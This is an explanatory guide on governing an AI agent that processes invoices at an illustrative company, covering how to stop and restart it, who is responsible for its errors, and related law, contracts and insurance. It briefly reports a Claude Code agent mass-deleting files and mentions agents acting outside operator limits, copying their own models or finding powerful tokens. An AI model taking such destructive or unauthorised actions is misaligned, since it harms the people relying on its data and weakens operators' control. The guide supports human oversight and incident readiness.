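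Restoring a whole database removes correct changes along with wrong ones and leaves other systems unchanged. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, newer customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, its payment provider, was still billing them. If Northmere restored last night's finance records, they would not show payments the bank had made today, and the agent might propose those payments again. Northmere would have to reconcile those records with the bank's before allowing new payments. For a few wrong records, compensation is usually safer than a full restore.

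### How to stop an agent

The Claude Code agent in Fadilpašić's report deleted more than 400 files a second, so nobody could have stopped it by hand in time to save most of them. Northmere's policy engine should halt the agent automatically when it exceeds a limit, such as ten changes to supplier records in a minute. Any clerk should also be able to stop it without asking permission, because a needless stop does much less harm than a continuing error.

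Stopping one program may leave others running. The agent's readings feed the payment code, which logs in under a separate identity and may have dozens of requests waiting. A full stop has five parts:

1. **Block new actions.** The policy engine refuses every call from the agent and the payment code. Staff then withdraw their tokens and any authority passed to other agents.
2. **Hold queued work.** Staff pause scheduled tasks, automatic retries and the treasurer's release. The mailbox keeps receiving invoices, and clerks handle the urgent ones.
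3. **Preserve evidence.** Before anyone restarts or deletes anything, staff copy the logs, prompts, queue, temporary files and exact version numbers. Restarting a server can erase what the agent had in memory.
4. **Find affected records.** An investigator lists every change since the last time the agent was known to work correctly, then follows each wrong value into later payments and reports.
5. **Repair or hold them.** Code applies the compensating actions, and clerks decide the cases it can't settle.

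Checking the work an agent did while it was faulty can be a large task. If a faulty release starts on Monday morning and someone notices at midday on Wednesday, the agent may have handled 2,500 invoices. If the fault affects only credit notes and these make up 2% of the total, clerks need to check about 50. They should still sample the rest in case the diagnosis is wrong.

Northmere has to prepare for this. Saul (2026), who manages incident response for customers of Amazon Web Services, recommends listing a system's identities and keys, mapping its data flows and writing a decision tree for containment. The tree should cover what staff can isolate without breaking live operations, and the consequences of doing nothing. Northmere's clerks couldn't check every invoice by hand while an agent is stopped, but most suppliers can wait a day or two for payment.

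### What the US guidance adds for deployers

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. The US agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices "may also apply to deployers". Its advice on stopping an agent from copying its own model has little relevance to a company that rents the model.

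Northmere should also be able to block or end an agent's activity quickly. It should define severity levels before an incident and hold drills. It should give outsiders a way to report problems, since a supplier may notice a missing payment before Northmere does. The guidance also covers near misses, such as an agent that finds a powerful token but fails to use it.

The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes outside its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. The PocketOS deletion appears to fit this definition, but the forged email at Northmere doesn't, because a thief asked for the new bank account. Northmere shouldn't delay stopping an agent to decide whether an incident fits, since in the first hour nobody may know whether an attacker was involved.

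### When to restart

The guidance calls for organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. For Northmere, that means meeting four conditions:

- Staff know the cause, or have blocked every route by which the same harm could happen again.
- They have repaired the affected records or put them on hold.
- The systems agree again, including with the bank.
- The case that failed is now a permanent test, and the corrected release passes it repeatedly.

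The agent owner should propose the restart, and someone who didn't make the correction should approve it. If the cause is still unknown, the agent can return with read-only access while clerks enter the changes.

A restarted agent also faces a backlog, which may be 2,000 invoices after two days. If it cleared them in an hour, nobody would have time to notice a remaining fault. Northmere could begin with 50 invoices, check them all and then increase the number. Clerks will have paid some of the waiting invoices by hand, without the agent's keys, so the finance system's rule of one payment per supplier and invoice number must also cover their payments.

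## Deciding who is responsible for what the agent does

Northmere can decide in advance who may propose restarting a stopped agent and who must approve the restart. Deciding who is responsible for the wrong payment that led to the stop is harder, because the person whose mistake caused the loss, the person who should have prevented it and the party that pays for it may all be different.

### Four questions after a wrong payment

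Northmere should answer four questions separately:

- What caused the error?
- Who had the duty to prevent it?
- Who must pay for it?
- Who must explain it?

What caused an incident is a question of fact, and the logs usually show several causes. The €18,400 theft depended on a forged email, an agent that accepted it, permission to change bank details, and an approval screen that showed the treasurer only a name and an amount. If any one of these had been missing, Northmere would probably have kept its money, so listing the causes doesn't identify who is responsible. The model is one of the causes, but it can't hold a duty or pay compensation.

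The company decides beforehand, within the limits of the law, who must prevent the agent's errors. Contracts, liability law and insurance determine who pays for them. What someone has to explain after an error depends on who is asking. A supplier wants to know when it will be paid, while an auditor wants to know which control failed.

### One loss with four possible causes

Bad data could send a payment of €18,400 to the wrong account even if the agent works perfectly. Suppose a procurement employee confirms a supplier's new account by phone but enters it in the record of another supplier with a similar name. When that other supplier sends an invoice, Northmere's code pays the wrong company. The procurement manager owns the supplier record and should have arranged for a second person to check the entry.

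An over-broad permission made the original theft possible. The procurement manager let the agent edit bank details, and the accounts payable manager, who owned the agent, ran it with that permission. Both had a duty here, because either could have asked why an invoice agent needed to change bank details.

A changed model could send money to the wrong account without any fraud. Suppose two sister companies each lease Northmere a machine for €18,400 a quarter, and their invoices list both companies' supplier and order numbers. The model provider replaces the version Northmere uses, and the new version picks the sister company's numbers from an invoice. That company's order is open and the amount matches, so every check passes and Northmere pays the wrong company. The platform team, which runs the shared software for Northmere's agents, should have noticed the new version. The agent owner should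 have had a test that included such invoices.

A careless approval could defeat a control that had worked until then. Suppose the policy engine holds a request to change a supplier's bank account, and a procurement employee approves it without calling the supplier, which breaks a clear rule. The employee is at fault, but if the procurement manager gave that employee 300 requests to check that day, the manager also failed in a duty, because busy reviewers often miss errors.

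| Cause | Who had the duty to prevent it | Who explains the failed control | Where Northmere might recover the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad supplier data | Procurement manager | Procurement manager | The company that received the payment |
| Over-broad permission | Procurement manager and agent owner | Both, including why the agent had the permission | The thief or an insurer |
| Changed model | Platform team and agent owner | Platform team, with the date and version of the change | The sister company, or the model provider if it broke its contract |
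| Careless approval | The employee who approved the change, and the manager who set the workload | Procurement manager | The thief or an insurer |

Northmere bears the loss first in all four cases, because paying the wrong party doesn't usually settle a debt to the right one. If the supplier was careless too, a court might put some or all of the loss on the supplier, for example when a thief wrote from the supplier's hijacked mailbox. Some US courts ask which side was in the better position to prevent the fraud. The employee who approved the change may face discipline but will seldom have to repay the money.

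The supplier shouldn't have to work out which of these cases applies. The agent owner should give the supplier one explanation and one payment date, even if the procurement manager was at fault.

### How a company divides responsibility internally

Northmere could divide the work among five roles:

| Role | At Northmere | What the role decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | Accounts payable manager | The agent's purpose, whether to propose a new release, and when to stop the agent |
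| System and data owners | Procurement manager, financial controller, head of legal, service desk manager | Who may change their records, and what counts as a correct entry |
| Platform team | IT staff who run the policy engine, identities and model versions | Which model versions agents may use, and whether an agent meets the technical requirements |
| Independent risk staff | A risk manager outside accounts payable and IT | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with the power to block a release |
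| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | What to test, but nothing in the agent's design or daily operation |

The risk manager needs to be independent of the agent owner, who gains from a quick release, and of the platform team, which would otherwise be judging its own work. Internal audit needs even more independence, because an auditor who helped choose the agent's permissions couldn't credibly assess them later.

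The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for three coordinated AI agents that draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate need, and remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on controls and access. The team that built the system watches for model changes so that users don't have to. Specialists check every draft before anyone relies on it.

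The PwC arrangement is a sensible starting point for Northmere, but it addresses an easier problem because its agents write drafts. A specialist can correct a mistake before it has any effect, and no other department's records change. IMDA's general illustration has a similar gap because it assigns duties to senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but not to the owners of the business systems an agent alters. At Northmere, that would leave out the procurement manager, who could have prevented the theft by refusing one permission.

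IMDA also recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Only the human user is specific enough for an agent that prepares payments. If the registry lists "Finance" as the owner, a clerk who sees a suspicious payment at 3 p.m. still has to find out who can decide what to do about it before it is released at 3.30 p.m.

### Whether one owner is enough

COSO calls for each AI tool to have a named owner. Staff then know whom to contact about a problem, and nobody can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. A single owner can also see the whole task, while each system's manager sees only part of it.

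The agent owner, here the accounts payable manager, did not have full control over any of the four causes of the loss. The manager doesn't control what procurement staff enter in the supplier record or whether they make their phone calls. The manager could have refused to run an agent with too many permissions, but only procurement had the right to remove those permissions from the supplier system. The manager could also have required better tests for the changed model, but depended on the platform team to report the new version.

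A single owner can therefore explain a failure and stop the agent, but cannot prevent every error. If Northmere made the accounts payable manager answer for everything, it would punish the manager for other people's decisions and give those people less reason to be careful.

The argument for shared responsibility is that people should answer for what they know and control. The head of legal is best placed to judge whether the contract archive marks the right version as current, and the platform team to judge a model's change history. Sharing responsibility can also prevent mistakes, because an agent owner who wants invoices cleared quickly may accept a risk that the procurement manager would refuse.

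Its weakness is that everyone may leave a problem to someone else. If one person is solely responsible for an alert and acts on 95% of them, 5% go unanswered. If four people share the same alerts and each acts on only half, because they expect the others to step in, about 6% go unanswered:

$$0.5^4 \approx 0.06$$

Four people would then do slightly worse than one. The real figure would probably be higher, because this calculation assumes they act independently, but all four are likely to be busy at the end of the month.

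Northmere can keep most of the benefits of both approaches if it shares the work but gives each duty to one person. The procurement manager is responsible for who can edit a bank account, and a named member of the platform team is responsible for reporting model changes. The agent owner is responsible for the whole task, which means checking that every duty is assigned to someone and stopping the agent if one isn't. If the agent owner and a system owner disagree about a permission, the agent goes without it until the finance director decides.

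Northmere can test this arrangement by giving its managers an invented wrong payment and asking each of them, separately, who should stop the agent, who should call the supplier and who should correct the record. If they name different people, or nobody, the company has found a gap that a thief could exploit.

### Why a company can't blame its AI

Northmere's internal chart doesn't bind a supplier, a customer or a court. An early chatbot case shows how little outsiders need to care which part of a company made a mistake. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduction after his trip, but the page it linked to contradicted this, as DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* explains.

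On 14 February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found for Moffatt against Air Canada. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from an agent or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as quoted by the law firm Lerners. It held that Air Canada owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The damages were $650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

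*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision about wrong information and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning fits Northmere well. If the agent writes to a supplier that payment will arrive within 14 days, Northmere can't disown the message just because a model wrote it. The supplier would still have to prove the rest of its claim, as Moffatt had to show that he relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result.

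California has since made a similar principle part of its law. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases of chatbots leading children to harm themselves as a reason for it in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), but the law's wording isn't limited to such cases.

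Suppose a supplier in California never receives its €18,400 and sues Northmere there. Northmere couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody told the agent to change the bank account. It could still argue that something else caused the loss, that the loss wasn't foreseeable, or that the supplier or the model provider was partly at fault. The foreseeability argument would be weak because fraud using changed bank details is common.

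The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right because AB 316 removes one defence without creating a new right to sue. It also applies to companies that develop AI, so a model provider can't use this defence against Northmere either.

### Mobley v. Workday and the supplier's share of responsibility

The US case *Mobley v. Workday* may show when the company that supplies an AI tool is liable alongside the company that uses it. The legal question is whether Workday, a software company, is an "agent" of the employers that use its products, meaning a person or company that acts for another.

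Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. US discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argues that the employers handed part of their hiring to Workday. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She let the claims of discriminatory effect proceed because Workday had allegedly taken part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

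In May 2025, Lin provisionally let applicants across the country join a collective claim of age discrimination. During the relevant period, Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications.

On 6 March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring this kind of claim under the federal law on age discrimination, HR Dive (2026) reports. She dismissed some claims under California law and one applicant's disability claim but let the plaintiffs correct them, and on 22 June she allowed the corrected claims to go ahead. One of these is that the software can screen out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

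The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for class actions and asked Lin to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them, and that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

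Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens the idea that a rejection by itself is evidence of AI screening. It doesn't show that the features had no effect, because that would require comparing how often each group of employers rejected similar candidates.

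So far, courts have decided which claims against Workday can continue, but none has found that Workday discriminated against anyone or was actually the employers' agent. Given the argument over evidence, a company that uses such a tool should record which features were on for each job and whether the software scored each applicant. Otherwise, neither the company nor the applicant may be able to show what happened.

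### How much of the decision the supplier made

Chang proposes classifying suppliers by how much their software influences a hiring decision. A supplier would be the employer's agent if its software rejects applicants before a person sees them, but not if it provides only a searchable database. If the software makes recommendations, the answer depends on how recruiters use them. Chang would treat a recommendation as a decision if recruiters are free to overrule the software but almost never do.

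An employer's careless habit of accepting every recommendation might therefore make its supplier liable as well. The employer would still be responsible for its own hiring.

The harder part of Chang's argument is control. In law, an agent normally acts under the control of the party it represents, but an employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that employers keep enough control because they can cancel the contract, switch off features, audit results and overrule decisions. Almost any customer of a software company can do at least some of these things, so this kind of control can't distinguish an agent from a tool supplier. The distinction has to depend on how much weight the software's output carries, and courts may disagree about how to measure that.

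Under the same test, a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers would probably be the only defendant, because the model's publisher has not contracted to do any of the company's work. The company might still save on fees.

In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, under consumer reporting laws instead of arguing that it was an employer's agent. California's employment rules have adopted something close to Mobley's theory. Since October 2025, they have defined an agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, even through an automated system.

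### Singapore's framework and deployers' duties in the EU

Singapore has chosen guidance over new liability rules. It launched IMDA's framework on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA published a revised version on 20 May. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. For Northmere, the framework is most useful as a checklist. If the company ignored it, a claimant might cite that as evidence of carelessness, but would have to base the claim on other law.

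The framework includes an example of how to limit shared responsibility between suppliers. The drug company MSD buys business software from several firms, and some of it includes AI agents. By default, MSD keeps each agent inside the product it came with, because each firm has tested its agent there but perhaps not in combination with the others. If something goes wrong inside that product, only one supplier is involved.

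The EU's AI Act, by contrast, creates binding duties for deployers of high-risk systems. If Northmere used an agent to screen job applicants, it would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if it presents a risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities;
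- tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

Northmere would also have to keep logs and inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on its own staff. An applicant it rejected on the basis of the system's output could ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act requires the deployer to provide this explanation, so Northmere couldn't refer the applicant to its software supplier instead.

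These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, the date many papers still give, but an amendment postponed them. Duties for uses such as recruitment now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028.

A deployer can also become a provider, which has much heavier duties. Northmere could become one by adapting its invoice agent to rank job applicants, because the new purpose would make the system high-risk. The platform team might see this as a small prompt change, so the agent's registry entry should state its purpose precisely, and any change of purpose should go to the risk manager.

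The Act allows authorities to fine a deployer that fails in these duties, but it doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, so most claims depend on each country's ordinary law.

### Whether EU product liability covers business losses

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive seems at first to let Northmere recover its money from a software supplier. It explicitly treats software as a product, and a claimant has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

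Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company can't. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for those purposes. It also doesn't cover financial loss on its own.

The directive therefore does not cover the stolen €18,400 and would not cover the cost of restoring Northmere's finance database. A sole trader might be able to claim for a computer damaged by faulty software if they used it both at work and at home, but not for business lost while it was broken. The company depends on its contracts to recover almost all the losses a business agent is likely to cause.

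### What supplier contracts cap and exclude

Under standard contracts, a company may recover less from its AI provider than it expects when an agent causes a loss. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 do not guarantee that the service's output is accurate. They exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and generally limit other liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 used the same 12-month limit, with exceptions such as gross negligence.

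Both companies also offered to indemnify customers, meaning to cover their legal costs and losses, against claims that the services infringe someone's intellectual property. In return, customers had to protect the supplier against certain claims arising from their own data or use of the service. Neither supplier's indemnity would cover an invoice paid to the wrong account. Suppliers revise such terms often, so Northmere has to check the version it signs.

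Suppose Northmere pays its model provider €3,000 a month, and a changed model sends five payments of €18,400 to the wrong companies before anyone notices. The loss is €92,000 if Northmere can't get the payments back, but the contract limits its claim to €36,000:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Five wrong payments | €92,000 |
| Fees for the previous 12 months | €36,000 |
| Loss above the limit | €56,000 |

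To recover even the €36,000, Northmere would have to show that the provider broke the contract. That is difficult if the provider never promised accurate output and was free to change the model, but easier if the contract requires 60 days' notice of a change and the provider gave none.

Chang argues that indemnities between software suppliers and employers can spread the cost of discrimination claims, and that Workday already negotiates such terms with its customers, though he doesn't quote any of the terms. An employer shouldn't assume that its contract includes this protection, because an indemnity for intellectual property claims doesn't cover an applicant's discrimination claim.

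IMDA advises companies to settle obligations for security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if important gaps remain. It also recommends asking for technical features such as separate identities for agents and logs of their tool calls. Technical features may help Northmere more than a higher liability limit, because a log that proves when the model changed could support a claim, and pinning the model version could prevent the loss.

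A small customer may be unable to change a large provider's standard terms. Northmere would then have to treat anything above the limit as its own risk and reduce that risk, for example by capping the total that its payment code can propose in a day.

### What insurers began to exclude in 2026

Insurance used to cover some AI losses because policies didn't mention AI. Insurers now address AI explicitly and often exclude it, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. These policies mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their property.

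Each exclusion is optional for the insurer and removes a different part of the cover:

| Form | What the policy no longer covers if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in insurance for products and completed work |

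The broadest form appears in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The two narrower forms are versions of Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025). The products version applies to injuries and damage that occur after a sale or a finished job. All three forms concern machine-learning systems that can create content or responses, which clearly includes the model in Northmere's agent.

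These exclusions would hardly affect the €18,400 theft, because a stolen payment is neither an injury nor damage to someone else's property. Cyber insurance is more relevant. Fenwick considers it the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and many insurers still treat those risks as part of familiar ones such as data breaches and social engineering fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money or information.

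Northmere should still ask its insurer whether the policy covers deception of software or only of employees. If it covers only employees, the insurer might argue that the forged email deceived software. Northmere could reply that the treasurer released the payment, but it would be better to settle the wording before a claim. It should also check the deductible, the part of each loss it must bear. With a deductible of €25,000, it would recover nothing for this theft even if the policy applied.

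The exclusions could matter more for a recruitment agent. Fenwick reports that several insurers have added "absolute" AI exclusions to policies that cover directors and employment claims. These might remove cover for a discrimination claim even if the employer only used a supplier's tool. Cover can also depend on how the claimant describes the case, since the same faulty system might lead to an employment claim, a privacy claim or a claim against the directors.

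Fenwick doesn't give figures for how many policies contain these exclusions, and it describes the US market, so a European company's policy may use quite different terms. Northmere can check its own coverage by giving its broker the four versions of the wrong payment and one claim from a rejected job applicant, then asking which policy would cover each and how much it would pay. If no policy would cover a case, the finance director should decide before the agent goes live whether the company can afford that loss.
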